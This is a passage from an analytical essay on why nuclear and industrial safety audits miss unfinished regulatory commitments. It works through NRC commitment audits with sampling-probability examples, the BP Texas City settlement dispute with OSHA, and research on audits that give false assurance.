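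The lack of any Notice of Deviation since 2007 is little evidence for or against weak checking. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About License Renewal Inspection Procedure (IP) 71003* describes the notice as a rarely used tool that dates from the reactor construction programme of the 1960s and 1970s. Inspectors can now treat most broken commitments as findings without a violation, or as performance deficiencies, the NRC's term for failures that a company could have foreseen and prevented. A count of notices would therefore miss most broken commitments even if auditors found all of them.

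The inspector general's study is strong evidence that the audits were uneven but weaker evidence that they missed much, because its team did not return to the plants to re-inspect commitments that project managers had passed. The percentages also come from 20 project managers' accounts of their own work, and three or four different answers would have shifted them noticeably.

### How small gaps reduce the chance of detection

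To see how these weaknesses combine, suppose a plant has 50 commitments. The company has recorded two unfinished ones as complete, and an auditor picks ten of the 50 at random.

Forty commitments stay outside the sample. The chance that the first unfinished one is among them is 40/50, and if it is, the chance that the second is too is 39/49. The chance that both are left out is therefore about 64 per cent, so the auditor has about a 36 per cent chance of drawing at least one.

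Now suppose that one of the two unfinished commitments never got onto the list. The auditor picks ten from the remaining 49, so the chance of drawing the other one is 10/49, or about 20 per cent. If half of all auditors accept the paperwork without checking the work, the chance of discovering an unfinished commitment falls to about 10 per cent.

The same method gives the effect of other changes:

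| Unfinished commitments on the list | Sample size | Auditors who check the work | Chance of discovering at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 10 | Half | 10% |
| One of two | 10 | All | 20% |
| Both | 10 | Half | 18% |
| Both | 10 | All | 36% |
| Both | 20 | All | 64% |
| Both | 34 | All | 90% |

Completing the list and checking the work each roughly double the auditor's chance of finding the unfinished work, and together they raise it from 10 to 36 per cent. This is the best argument for the procedural view, since neither change requires better people or new legal powers. But even with both changes, the auditor misses the unfinished work almost two times out of three. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding it, the auditor would have to examine 34 of the 50 commitments. If the effort grew in proportion, a 60-hour audit would take about 200 hours.

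The NRC tells project managers to choose commitments from a variety of systems and engineering disciplines, and a sensible project manager will also favour the ones that matter most to safety. Serious failures are therefore more likely to turn up in real audits than in the example, which assumes random selection. The example is probably also too harsh in assuming that half of auditors are fooled. An auditor who never leaves the office can still notice that a work order has no signature, and some commitments concern only documents.

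The size of the list matters even more, and estimates of it vary widely. A plant that makes three to ten new commitments a year makes 9 to 30 in three years, so a sample of ten would cover at least a third of them. If two of 30 commitments were unfinished, the sample would have a 56 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

At the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, however, the company was tracking about 5,300 items as regulatory commitments, according to *Status of Recommendations* (Dingbaum, 2013), a memo from the inspector general's office on the NRC's response to the office's report. With two unfinished items among 5,300, a random sample of ten would include one of them less than once in 200 audits.

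Project managers avoid this problem by sampling mainly from the last three years, but commitments older than that fall outside the group that the 2009 instruction told them to sample. The forgotten commitment of 1979 was far outside that period, so a project manager who followed the instruction perfectly would have had no reason to look at it.

### The reassuring audits of 1998

The NRC had looked at the same question before, with a much more reassuring result. After problems at the Millstone and Maine Yankee plants raised doubts about how companies tracked their commitments to the regulator, NRC staff audited commitments at eight other plants: Three Mile Island, FitzPatrick, Sequoyah, Hatch, Perry, Kewaunee, Callaway and River Bend. They finished in May 1998. In *Staff and Industry Activities Pertaining to the Management of Commitments*, Callan (1998), then the NRC's executive director for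 operations, told the commissioners that the staff had found "only minor, isolated cases" in which companies failed to implement commitments fully.

This is the main evidence against the procedural view. If companies almost always do what they promise, an auditor who finds nothing is usually right, and better procedures would mainly make audits more expensive without changing the result.

There are some good reasons to think compliance was high. The audits found minor failures, so they could detect at least some problems. They also showed that the main purpose of the companies' tracking programmes was to carry out commitments on time. In an earlier evaluation, in 1994, NRC staff had concluded that companies managed their commitments effectively. Many companies were then unsure when they could change a commitment without asking the NRC, so they reported changes even when these didn't matter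 to safety. Companies that report too much are unlikely to be careless about their commitments in general.

But a clean result is good evidence only if the audits were likely to find unfinished commitments. Suppose again, for illustration, that each of the eight plants had two unfinished commitments among 50. If each audit had a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one, the chance that all eight found nothing would be less than 3 per cent. A clean result would then be good evidence that the plants had fewer unfinished commitments than that. If each audit had only a 10 per cent chance, all eight would find nothing about 43 per cent of the time, and a clean result would be only weak evidence against widespread non-completion.

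To judge which of these is closer to the truth, we would need to know how many commitments the staff examined and whether they inspected the work itself. Callan's account of the results includes neither. Callan does say that the audits covered commitments from licensing submissions, which are among the easiest to trace because each has a file at the NRC. Companies could have been worse at keeping promises they made in other settings.

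Compliance can also be high even when audits are poor at detecting failures. The audits of 1998 support the claim that most commitments are routine and that the people who made them usually carry them out. The audits are far less useful for finding the rare commitment that everyone has forgotten, which is the kind of failure the procedural view is meant to explain.

### How to tell good compliance from weak audits

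The most direct test would be to have a second team inspect the equipment, software or practice behind commitments that an auditor has already passed. If the second team found almost no unfinished work, the low number of audit findings would reflect good compliance, but if it found much more, the first audit was weak. The NRC could also physically verify the work in a random half of its audits and compare the results with the other half.

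A third method estimates the number of missed commitments from two independent audits of the same plant, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one auditor finds four unfinished commitments, another finds five, and two appear in both results. The second auditor found two of the first auditor's four, which suggests that the second auditor finds about half of all unfinished commitments. If the second auditor's five are half the total, the plant has about ten. Together the auditors found seven, so both missed about three. The estimate is too low if both auditors tend to miss the same commitments, for example because both work from the company's list.

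In the 1990s the NRC sent more thorough teams to some plants, to check their design rather than their commitments. Agency engineers and design specialists from outside firms checked whether the plants matched their original design and their safety analysis reports (NRC, 1997). Three Mile Island was one of the first three plants they visited, and about a year later it was also one of the eight plants in the commitment audits. Such a team could have rechecked a few dozen commitments during its visit, which would have shown how much the lighter audits missed.

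The same problem of interpretation arose in March 2026, when the NRC cut back its routine inspections of operating reactors. The agency said its review had found several areas that needed significant inspection resources but produced "very few findings or safety benefits", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). It also pointed to long-term evidence that plants had improved since 2000. But a low number of findings justifies cutting inspections only if those inspections would have found the problems that were there.

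The change will also make later counts harder to interpret. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), inspectors will document fewer findings of very low safety significance. A fall in recorded findings after 2026 will therefore partly reflect the new rules, whatever happens at the plants. Broken commitments are especially likely to fall into this lowest category because few cause immediate danger.

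### How the NRC revised its audits

The NRC has tried the procedural remedy several times, and the changes it made each time show how far it was willing to go. The first attempt followed the 2002 discovery that boric acid from the cooling system had eaten deep into the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

An NRC task force on the lessons of Davis-Besse examined how the agency dealt with problems common to many plants. The NRC writes to all the affected companies, and a group of reactor owners or another industry body may then propose a solution on their behalf. The task force recommended guidance for accepting such solutions, including provisions for verifying that individual companies and owners' groups did what they had agreed. The NRC can accept an owners' group's proposal even if one of the group's members never carries it out.

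In September 2004 the NRC revised its commitment instruction to require each company to state in writing that it was bound by a commitment an industry group had made for it. This helps with the first condition for detection, because it puts the promise in the files of the right plant. For verification, project managers are to ask the colleague in charge of the issue whether they should check particular commitments in their next audit, and the colleague may say no. Seven years later, despite the task force's concern with verification, half of the project managers told the inspector general that they would not physically inspect the work.

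The inspector general's report led to larger changes. In September 2012 the NRC gave project managers a list of five kinds of source to search when they draw up a sample:

- the company's own list or database of commitments
- requests for licence amendments, and the NRC's safety evaluations
- the company's answers to generic letters, which the NRC sends to many plants at once
- correspondence about NRC bulletins and information notices
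- other letters on the official file, such as answers to violations

Project managers also had to confirm that the company had entered every sampled commitment in its tracking system, a comparison between archive and company list that few of them had described in 2011. They now had to read the company's full list of open commitments too, whatever their age. A promise from 1979 would be missing from that list if someone had closed it by mistake in 1985.

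The revisions did much less for physical verification. The inspector general had recommended that the NRC expect project managers to make sure commitments are properly implemented "in the plant facility, procedures, program, or other plant documentations". The NRC responded with a list of records to inspect, which grouped walks through the plant with completed work orders in a single item. It added that physical checks "may enhance the audit" in some instances. A project manager can therefore still finish an audit without looking at any equipment, although all the branch chiefs had said in 2011 that project managers should.

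In 2009 the NRC estimated that an audit would take about 60 hours, and it gave the same figure in 2013. By then it had also asked project managers to search more sources, read the full list of open commitments, and review every safety evaluation from the past three years for promises that should have been requirements. This extra work leaves less time to inspect the plant.

The NRC also decided against a central database. The inspector general had recommended one for commitments significant for safety or necessary for a licensing decision, depending on how many there were. To find out, the NRC looked at the audits it had issued from April to December 2012. None had identified a "misapplied" commitment, meaning one that the agency had relied on when it should have imposed a requirement. An audit report on the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, issued soon afterwards, identified six. The company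 had carried out all six, so the mistake had no consequences for safety.

According to Dingbaum, the NRC concluded that misapplied commitments were not pervasive and that a database was impractical. It cited Grand Gulf, where the company had made more than 36,000 entries in its system since setting it up. Instead of creating a database, the NRC promised to open a tracking item whenever an audit found a misapplied commitment that still needed attention. It added this rule to the instruction in September 2013, and by November the inspector general had closed all five recommendations.

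The objection about numbers is weaker than it looks, because only 77 of the 5,300 regulatory commitments at Grand Gulf were open action items, and the inspector general had asked the NRC to track only the important ones. The NRC also considered only whether a database would help identify commitments that should have been requirements, while the inspector general was also worried about forgotten commitments, such as the promise of 1979. The tracking items that the NRC opens after an auditor finds a misapplied commitment don't cover commitments that no auditor has found.

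The Limerick case, however, shows that auditors can find more when told what to look for. Project managers had not routinely looked for this kind of mistake before the inspector general's report. Within about a year of being told to, one of them found six cases at a single plant, all involving commitments from an April 2011 NRC safety evaluation.

The inspection cuts of 2026 apply to the NRC's inspection programme, and the inspector general noted in 2011 that the commitment audits were not part of it. The cuts therefore do not settle whether the three-yearly audits continue. But the agency is also moving resources from oversight to licensing, and the Commission wants regional inspectors to be able to work on licensing. This shift makes a voluntary extra hour at the plant harder to justify to a branch chief.

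### The more thorough inspection for licence renewal

The NRC checks one group of commitments much more thoroughly. When a company applies to run a reactor beyond its original licence, it promises to manage the ageing of pipes, tanks, cables and other parts. Inspectors check these promises under Inspection Procedure 71003, usually before the extra years begin, and project managers normally leave them out of the three-yearly audits.

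When the NRC revised the procedure in 2008, it expected to send four inspectors and a team leader to each site for about two weeks. Including preparation and reporting, it estimated about 1,120 hours per reactor, nearly 19 times the estimate for a commitment audit. The comparison is rough, because the team also examines whether the company's programmes for managing ageing are technically sound.

Inspectors do part of the inspection while the reactor is shut down for refuelling or maintenance, so that they can watch some of the promised work. At the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, for example, they planned to watch technicians use ultrasound to measure the thickness of the steel liner around the reactor. The main team inspection comes later, about three to six months before the original licence runs out, which leaves the company time to correct what the inspectors find.

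The legal position is also stronger, because the NRC lists many of these commitments in a condition of the renewed licence, which makes them requirements. Inspectors can report a violation if the company has not met one. For the other commitments, they can still record a finding, using the company's own promise as the standard.

Even so, the NRC accepts documents as evidence for part of the work. Many of the commitments are to inspect something at regular intervals during the extra years, which have not begun when the team visits. The NRC treats such a programme as implemented when the company has approved the procedures, scheduled the tasks in its database with reasonable dates, and made the necessary resources available. This is sensible, since nobody can inspect work that is not yet due. But an inspector who sees a task in the database in 2008 cannot know whether anyone will do it in 2015.

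These inspections could supply the comparison that the 1998 audits lacked. If large teams with legal powers find few unfinished commitments, that would support the view that companies mostly keep their promises. It would not prove that companies keep their unchecked commitments equally well, because a company that expects five inspectors will take particular care over the commitments they are coming to check. Finding many unfinished commitments would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that companies leave work undone even when they know a large team is coming.

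### What happened when an audit used the better method

An audit at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania shows both the value and the limits of good procedure. It began on 26 September 2011, a week after the inspector general's report came out and a year before the NRC revised its instruction. According to the NRC's *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Units 1 and 2* (2011), the auditors searched the agency's own licensing records and chose their sample from those before asking the company to show what it had done about each commitment.

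For most of the sample, the company could do so. For one commitment, its staff searched for more than two days before finding that nobody had ever entered it in the tracking system. The company had promised to revise part of its technical specifications, the binding limits on how it runs the reactor, when it put a set of new NRC rules into effect. It offered the auditors two tracking entries as evidence, one about evaluating the new rules and the other about asking the NRC to amend the licence, but neither was about making the revision at the promised time.

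An auditor who sampled from the company's list could not have picked this commitment. A hurried auditor might also have accepted the two entries, which looked relevant. The audit therefore supports the procedural view on both points, and it took only an archive search, a few days on site and some persistence. The auditors established that the company had not tracked the work and could not show that it was done on time, but they did not establish that the work was left undone.

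The 2011 audit also found that the company had issued a new version of its procedure without adopting any of the recommendations from the previous audit, in 2008. One was that the company's regulatory affairs staff should close commitments, because at the time a supervisor in the group that did the work could sign them off. Another was to create a flow chart for entering, completing and closing commitments. The 2011 auditors repeated both recommendations, and the company said it would revise the procedure.

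A more complete list and closer inspection would not have helped with this, because the NRC had already found the weakness and told the company about it in writing. Likewise, the 2006 inspectors at Chalk River had the unconnected pumps in their sample and noticed the gap, but did not record it as a possible violation. Sampling and checking can lead an auditor to unfinished work, but whether the auditor then calls it a broken promise depends first on what the auditor thinks the company promised.

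## The view that the parties disagreed about what was promised

An auditor can test a commitment only if it has a fixed meaning, and many do not. The company and the regulator each think they know what the words cover, and they may not compare their readings until after the due date. An auditor who then finds half the work done has no agreed standard to judge it by. The auditor may therefore fail to class the gap as a breach, which is the fourth condition for detection, even when the list is complete, the sample is large and the auditor has inspected the equipment. Such a disagreement can also explain why honest staff close a commitment that the regulator still considers open.

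### How a promise becomes unclear

The most obvious cause is loose wording. Verbs such as "implement", "address" and "improve" leave unclear how much work is enough. The phrase "fully operational" in the Chalk River licence had the same problem, because nobody had tied it to a list of what the seven upgrades contained. The auditor has to choose an interpretation, often after hearing only the one given by the company's staff.

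A promise can also be clear at first and shrink later without anyone deciding to break it. Suppose engineers split a delayed part off a project so they can finish the rest. A year later, their successors describe the missing part as an optional improvement, and an auditor who reads the current project plan finds everything in it complete.

When a commitment's legal status is uncertain, people can agree about what the company said it would do and still disagree about whether it must. Some NRC staff dealt with this by inventing their own categories. Lochbaum (2011) highlighted their distinction between "big C" and "small C" commitments in *NRC Doesn't Know the Meaning of Commitment*, a scathing commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. A project manager had explained that "big C" commitments were significant for safety and could become licence conditions. An inspector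 who finds an unfinished "small C" commitment may see no reason to report it, while a colleague who draws the line elsewhere would report it.

Some broken promises, however, leave little room for disagreement about what was promised. Lochbaum recalls that the owner of Davis-Besse promised the NRC under oath in 1988 to implement a programme to control boric acid corrosion, and promised it again in 1999 after acid damaged a valve. No sensible reading of that promise covers a programme that let acid corrode the reactor's lid for years, although "implement a programme" is loose enough that an auditor might have accepted a procedure manual as proof.

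### What went wrong at Millstone and Maine Yankee

According to Callan, NRC staff were already working on what counted as a commitment in 1994, and in January 1996 they accepted an industry guideline on how companies could change one. They returned to the subject because of problems at two plants, Millstone in Connecticut and Maine Yankee in Maine. In February 1997, they sent the commissioners a paper on each plant. Both papers dealt with the licensing basis, the requirements, plant documents and written commitments under which the NRC allows a plant to run.

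According to Callan, the NRC's inspector general found that at Maine Yankee the agency's staff had not tracked commitments and had relied on companies for information about the licensing basis. Maine Yankee had also cited a topical report, a technical report that the NRC approves once so that companies can cite it in later applications. The NRC had approved this report subject to conditions and limits, and the inspector general found that NRC staff did not make sure the company stayed within them.

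NRC staff did not normally regard such conditions as commitments. An auditor who asked for Maine Yankee's commitments could have received a list that was complete by the staff's definition and still have had no reason to check the conditions.

Callan attributed the problems at both plants at least partly to a lack of effective guidance for NRC staff on establishing and maintaining the licensing basis. He also mentioned misunderstandings at Maine Yankee and concern that the NRC could not enforce commitments. His account supports the view that unclear meaning was part of the trouble. But Callan was a senior manager explaining his own agency's failures, and a lack of guidance is easier to admit than a failure to check. The inspector general's finding that nobody tracked the commitments fits the procedural view just as well.

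The NRC first tried to remove the doubt about the commitments' legal status. In March 1997 it began a pilot programme, writing important commitments from some companies' applications into a new appendix to their licences. This turned the commitments into requirements, so the companies needed the NRC's approval to change them. By September 1998, the staff had concluded that the practice created "unwarranted administrative burdens" and planned to stop it except for significant safety matters. They preferred to keep commitments as a separate category because these gave both sides flexibility.

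### The ranking and the industry guideline

Callan's alternative was a formal ranking of licensing information with four levels. The top three were requirements, the documents that every plant must keep, and commitments, which the NRC later described to licensees. The fourth level, which only Callan's version had, was for information that companies and the NRC routinely exchange, such as how a company plans to repair an ordinary fault. The 1998 audits had shown that people could read the existing definition of a commitment to cover much of this information.

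The level affects how an inspector responds to the same unfinished work. Suppose a company writes that it will replace a worn gasket and then does not. If the statement is a commitment, the NRC can send a Notice of Deviation. If it is routine information, Callan's staff thought the NRC should not pursue the failure unless it also broke a requirement, for example because a leak stopped a safety system from working.

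Callan also hoped that a clearer definition of a commitment would make it easier for the NRC to use an exception in its rules. The agency must normally carry out a formal analysis before it orders a company to change an existing plant, but not when the order brings the plant into line with the company's own written commitments.

The NRC again relied on the industry to define a commitment, and the industry revised its guideline in 1999. The Nuclear Energy Institute advised companies to separate commitments in their letters from "voluntary enhancements" and descriptive information. It also narrowed what a company promises after breaking a rule. The company normally commits to comply again by a certain date and can choose how. A company that planned to correct a fire hazard with a new door can fit sprinklers instead, provided that they satisfy the rule. An auditor should then check whether the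 company complied by the date and disregard the missing door.

To catch conflicting readings, companies are also advised to check the NRC's inspection reports and safety evaluations for restatements of their promises, and to correct any errors promptly in writing. If both sides did this, many disagreements would surface years before an audit.

To change a commitment, the company works through five questions:

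1. Do NRC rules already control changes to the document that contains the commitment? If so, the company follows those rules.
2. Is the change significant to safety? If so, the company drops the change or takes it to the NRC.
3. Did the company make the commitment in order to comply with a requirement again? If it needs more time and can justify the delay, it tells the NRC before the original date.
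4. Did the NRC rely on the commitment, for instance in a safety evaluation? If the work is still unfinished, the company tells the NRC before the promised date. If the work is done, the company reports the change later in a periodic summary.
5. Did the company make the commitment to stop a fault from recurring? If it is still needed for that purpose, the company reports the change in the summary. Otherwise it can change or drop the commitment without telling the NRC.

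The company records its answers on a form, usually with a justification of one or two sentences. If it does not have to notify the NRC, it keeps the form for the life of the plant.

The process is a good remedy for quiet changes of scope, but it starts only when someone recognises that a commitment is changing. AECL's managers skipped their own scope review for the pumps because they did not recognise this. The label "voluntary enhancement" also carries a risk. The regulator can object at once if a company uses the label in its original letter, but a label that first appears after the work has fallen behind is weak evidence of what the company promised.

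The ranking and the guideline did not produce a common understanding of commitments, at least among NRC staff. In 1998 both the staff and the companies disagreed among themselves about which actions were commitments. Thirteen years later, as Lochbaum points out, 27 per cent of the NRC staff interviewed by the inspector general's auditors thought the agency could base its regulatory decisions on commitments, and the rest thought it could not. In September 2012 the NRC added instructions on the definition and proper use of commitments to its office guidance, and it trained its staff. The industry guideline has always been optional, and the NRC accepted the revised version in 2000 as one satisfactory method.

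### The dispute at BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 contract workers and injured at least 170 other people. According to the *BP History Fact Sheet* from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, BP signed a settlement on 22 September 2005 and agreed to pay $21 million in penalties. BP also had to hire an independent auditor, carry out all of the auditor's feasible recommendations, and determine whether individual pieces of equipment had adequate pressure relief. The settlement gave OSHA a say in the choice of auditor.

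These promises were clearly legal requirements because they were part of a final legal order. The case therefore mainly tests the effect of loose wording.

The auditor reported in June 2006 and recommended, among other things, that BP implement an industry standard for safety instrumented systems, which are sensors and controls that automatically stop a process when it becomes dangerous. In December 2008, an outside consultant reported on BP's method for its relief valve studies. BP says it had completed about 660 required actions and recommendations by the deadline of 22 September 2009.

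OSHA began a long inspection in May 2009. In August, it warned BP by letter that failure to correct certain issues by 23 September would break the agreement, as reported in Claims Journal's *OSHA Says BP Texas Refinery Has Failed to Improve Safety Since Blast* (2009). On 21 September, BP petitioned to change its deadlines. It said the petition was an attempt to clarify its obligations and dates for five of the 660 actions, which concerned relief valves and safety control systems. OSHA refused an amended version on 15 October.

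At the end of that month, OSHA issued 270 notices of failure to abate, meaning failure to correct a cited violation in time, and proposed penalties of $56.7 million for them. It also issued 439 citations for new wilful violations, with another $30.7 million in penalties. Labor Secretary Hilda Solis, whose department includes OSHA, said in a department statement that BP had allowed "hundreds of potential hazards to continue unabated". Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath* reports that the refinery's manager, Keith Casey, replied that BP believed it was "in full compliance with the settlement agreement".

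BP's five actions and OSHA's 270 notices largely describe the same dispute. OSHA based all the notices on two provisions of the settlement and counted the failures separately, some by process unit and others by piece of equipment. Each notice carried a penalty of $7,000 a day for 30 days, or $210,000. OSHA then found that it had issued 29 of them twice by mistake, which reduced the total penalty to $50.61 million. Neither count is a good measure of how much safety work BP had left undone.

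### What the two sides disagreed about

One provision concerned pressure relief valves, which open to release gas or liquid before a vessel bursts. OSHA's *Notice of Failure to Abate Alleged Violation* (2009) alleged that BP had not audited pressure relief in its process units against "best practices in the industry". But OSHA and BP interpreted those practices differently. Some pressure is lost in the pipe between a vessel and its valve, and if the loss is too large the valve may flutter open and shut. OSHA held that a loss of more than 3 per cent of the pressure at which the valve opens broke its rules, while BP held that a loss of up to 5 per cent could be acceptable.

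The other provision covered the auditor's recommendation on safety instrumented systems, which BP was to implement "as soon as possible". OSHA took "implemented" to mean "installed and commissioned". But a company could also think it was implementing a standard once it had adopted the procedures and was working through its equipment in order of risk. The recommendation had no deadline of its own, so an inspector who visited in 2007 and found no new system on a dangerous furnace could not easily have called BP late. This is the best evidence from Texas City that loose wording can make an audit ineffective.

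The parties settled the notices on 12 August 2010 without deciding who was right. BP agreed to pay the full $50.61 million and to set aside $500 million for the remaining work. OSHA's *Stipulation and Agreement* (2010) refers to activities that "OSHA maintains" were still due, and includes an exhibit listing those that "BP Products maintains" it had already completed. BP denied the alleged facts and did not admit breaking the earlier settlement.

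They left the 3 per cent question to the separate case over the 439 citations. Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official, said this case was about relief valves and BP's interpretation of industry standards, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BP to Pay $50.6 Million Fine for Failures at Refinery* (2010). In July 2012, BP agreed to pay another $13,027,000 to resolve 409 of the citations. EHS Today's *BP to Pay $13 Million in OSHA Penalties* reported that BP was still contesting the other 30, which all concerned relief valves and accepted engineering practice.

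BP kept contesting those 30 citations even though it had settled nearly everything else, and its position was specific enough for an engineer to check. This is some evidence that BP honestly disagreed. But correcting the valves would have cost money, and BP had good reason to avoid a finding of wilful violation.

The evidence of honest disagreement is weaker for the safety instrumented systems. In the notices, OSHA pointed to hazards that BP itself had identified as "residual risk". These hazards either had no assigned safety function or had one that BP had not yet installed and commissioned. BP therefore knew that the equipment was missing, and could disagree only about whether it was overdue. BP filed its petition one day before the deadline, after OSHA's warning letter. A company confused about its obligations could have asked for clarification much earlier. The request for new dates also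 fits poorly with the claim of full compliance, although lawyers often prepare a fallback position.

Texas City shows that two expert organisations can work under the same text for four years and still dispute what it requires. The case does not establish that BP's reading was sincere, because no tribunal ruled on the notices and BP had tens of millions of dollars at stake. Despite the disagreement, OSHA's inspectors found the gaps and classed them as breaches once they had a firm deadline and were willing to insist on their own reading.

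### Whether precise promises make matters worse

The obvious remedy is to write commitments more precisely, but critics can object that a company will then do only what the text requires. For example, a company might promise only to keep the pressure loss in the pipe leading to each relief valve below 3 per cent. It could keep that promise by fitting valves too small to protect the vessels, because a smaller valve lets less fluid through and so reduces the pressure loss.

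Precision may also discourage companies from promising anything. The Nuclear Energy Institute advises them to weigh the cost of a commitment over the life of the plant before making it. It also advises them to correct urgent safety problems immediately, but not to promise a specific response to an inspection finding until they have the written report and have worked out the cause. It suggests a "sunset clause", a set period after which the company evaluates whether the commitment is effective. This advice is reasonable, but it shows that companies become more careful about promises when they expect to be held to them. The NRC's abandoned pilot programme suggests that regulators find rigid promises burdensome too.

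A partial answer is that a promise nobody can test may be worse than no promise, since a regulator may rely on it when deciding what else to require. The better answer is that a commitment can include its own test of completion by stating what the company must show, by when and to whom. It can also state how the company may change the plan.

The 2010 agreement between OSHA and BP does this in unusual detail. BP had to certify completion of each of five groups of work within ten business days of finishing it. It also had to pay for independent experts, whom OSHA could reject, to verify the work and report every quarter. The experts would check a random 10 per cent of the completed relief valve evaluations to confirm that BP had installed and commissioned the corrections it reported. They would check every case involving the most dangerous hazards, those needing three or more layers of protection.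 Both the experts and OSHA could inspect the equipment.

The agreement also made promising less risky for BP. For much of the permanent equipment, BP promised to submit a final schedule by 12 February 2012, so it did not have to invent completion dates for work it had not yet planned. It could petition for more time, and it had to do the work on idle equipment only if it wanted to restart that equipment.

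Some of the old vagueness remained. BP still had to correct faulty equipment "in a safe and timely manner" and to follow good engineering practice, the phrase the two sides disagreed about. This was probably unavoidable, because no list of measurements can replace an engineer's judgement about whether a valve is adequate, and a company could exploit any list meant to do so. But the parties kept the disagreement from obstructing the audit by requiring BP to list every relief system with a loss above 3 per cent, whether or not that broke the rules. An auditor could check the list for accuracy without taking a side.

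### A vague commitment rewritten

The recommendation to implement the standard for safety instrumented systems "as soon as possible" shows what a completion test can add. A version that an auditor could use might read as follows, with invented terms except for the final deadline:

> 1. By 31 December 2006, BP will send OSHA a numbered list of every hazard at the refinery that needs an automatic safety system under the standard, with a completion date for each system. No date will be later than 22 September 2009.
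> 2. A system is complete when BP has installed it and an engineer from outside the project has watched it stop the process in a test that simulates the hazard.
> 3. Until a system is complete, BP will protect workers from the hazard with a temporary measure named in the list.
> 4. BP may change a date, or replace a system with another measure, only if OSHA agrees in writing before the original date.

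An auditor in 2008 could choose ten numbers from the list, look up the dates, ask for the test records and inspect the equipment. If a system was due in March and was still missing in April, with no written agreement to a change, the auditor could record a missed commitment without having to decide what "implement" means. The second clause also makes it harder to satisfy the wording without providing a working system, because a system that BP had bolted in place but never connected would fail the test.

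The list is the weak point, because BP could leave out any hazard it judged not to need an automatic system. An auditor would have to compare the list with the company's hazard studies, and would sometimes need an engineer's help to decide whether an omission was reasonable. BP might also have refused a final deadline before it knew how many systems it needed. In that case, OSHA would at least have learned in 2006 that the two sides had different expectations.

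A completion test also helps only if the auditor is asked to apply it. An auditor asked to confirm that BP has a sound procedure for commissioning safety systems can read and approve the procedure without opening any test records.

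## The view that audits examine management systems instead of completed work

Many audits examine a company's management system, meaning the policies, procedures, responsibilities and records through which it organises its safety work. Auditors who approve a procedure without opening a test record may therefore be doing what the company asked. On this view, audits miss unfinished commitments because auditing by its nature examines the system instead of completed work, so more auditing reassures people further without finding many more of those commitments.

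This view goes further than the complaint that auditors use poor lists or check carelessly. In the earlier example, a plant has 50 commitments, two of which the company has wrongly recorded as complete. An auditor who checks only for an owner, a due date and a signature will find all three for every commitment and miss both errors. Checking all 50 commitments instead of ten takes five times as much work, but the chance of detection is still zero.

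### How the system takes the place of the work

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made the best-known case for this view in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argues that a large organisation does far more than an outsider can observe, so the auditor examines the controls by which the organisation supervises itself. The auditor can only examine controls that leave a record, so the organisation adds forms, sign-offs and committees. The auditor reports that these are in order, and readers take the report as reassurance about the hazard.

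On this view, audits can miss unfulfilled safety commitments even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?* (Le Coze and Dupré, 2012) quotes Power's view that auditing tends to reproduce formal structure "regardless of demonstrable effectiveness" and ends in a "certificate of comfort".

Power wrote about finance, medicine and the environment, so applying his argument to refineries and reactors extends it. Le Coze and Dupré think it applies there too. They recall that in 2004 the French authorities read an in-depth accident investigation and asked why nobody did such work before accidents. Part of Le Coze and Dupré's answer is that auditors of safety management systems look at an organisation's formal structure, while investigators also ask how people made decisions when they were short of time and money, or had to contradict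 a superior.

The same thing can happen on a building site. In *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, a podcast conversation with the safety researcher Ben Hutchinson, Kell remembers visiting a site as head of a construction company. The staff proudly showed him their up-to-date safety folders. He then looked outside and saw that the edge of the deck had no handrail.

Hutchinson's example is the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The mine's ventilation plan claimed to follow the best international standards and seemed to cover the danger of gas, but in practice it could not serve its purpose. A manager who knew the plan existed had a reason to worry less about gas, and an audit confirming its existence would have strengthened that reason.

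### Confidence without knowledge

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) offer a narrower idea that is easier to test. They call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term applies only if someone carried out a specific activity, people intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety, and it left the organisation's beliefs unchanged. The beliefs that count are those of the decision-makers, even if the inspector who did the work has doubts.

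Research on probative blindness treats work that nobody did as a separate problem. A promised test that never took place is therefore not probatively blind, but an audit that overlooks the missing test can be.

Rae and Alexander looked for such activities in the official accounts of four disasters or near-disasters: battery failures on the Boeing 787, the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme. The Boeing case best illustrates how extra layers of review can add confidence without adding information. The battery's manufacturer drove a nail through one cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to the others. The company that designed the battery system used this result in its risk analysis, Boeing reviewed that analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's work. The risk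 analysis put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the fleet's first 52,000 hours.

The manufacturer also scanned every finished battery for defects and rejected less than 1 per cent, but investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show the defects. Physical verification, which many nuclear commitment audits lacked, depends on the inspector's ability to see what is wrong.

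The insulation programme is the closest of the four cases to an ordinary audit. The Australian government began paying for home insulation in 2009, and many inexperienced firms entered the trade. Some officials had worried about "fraud", which they took to include incompetent installers and poor work, but by the time the concern reached the auditors it meant only financial fraud. In the first phase they inspected fewer than 1 per cent of installations and mostly examined paperwork. Two of the four young men who died were electrocuted when they used metal staples to fix foil insulation, a practice that checking invoices would not have revealed.

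Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness:

- People already believe strongly that the system is safe.
- Their aim has shifted from learning about safety to complying with a standard.
- They regard a check as successful if it finds no problems.
- Managers want certainty and a closed file.
- The people who do the check lack the right method, knowledge or staff.
- Safety specialists work apart from the designers and operators.
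- A problem would be hard to deal with, because there is no time or money to fix it or because admitting it would be embarrassing.

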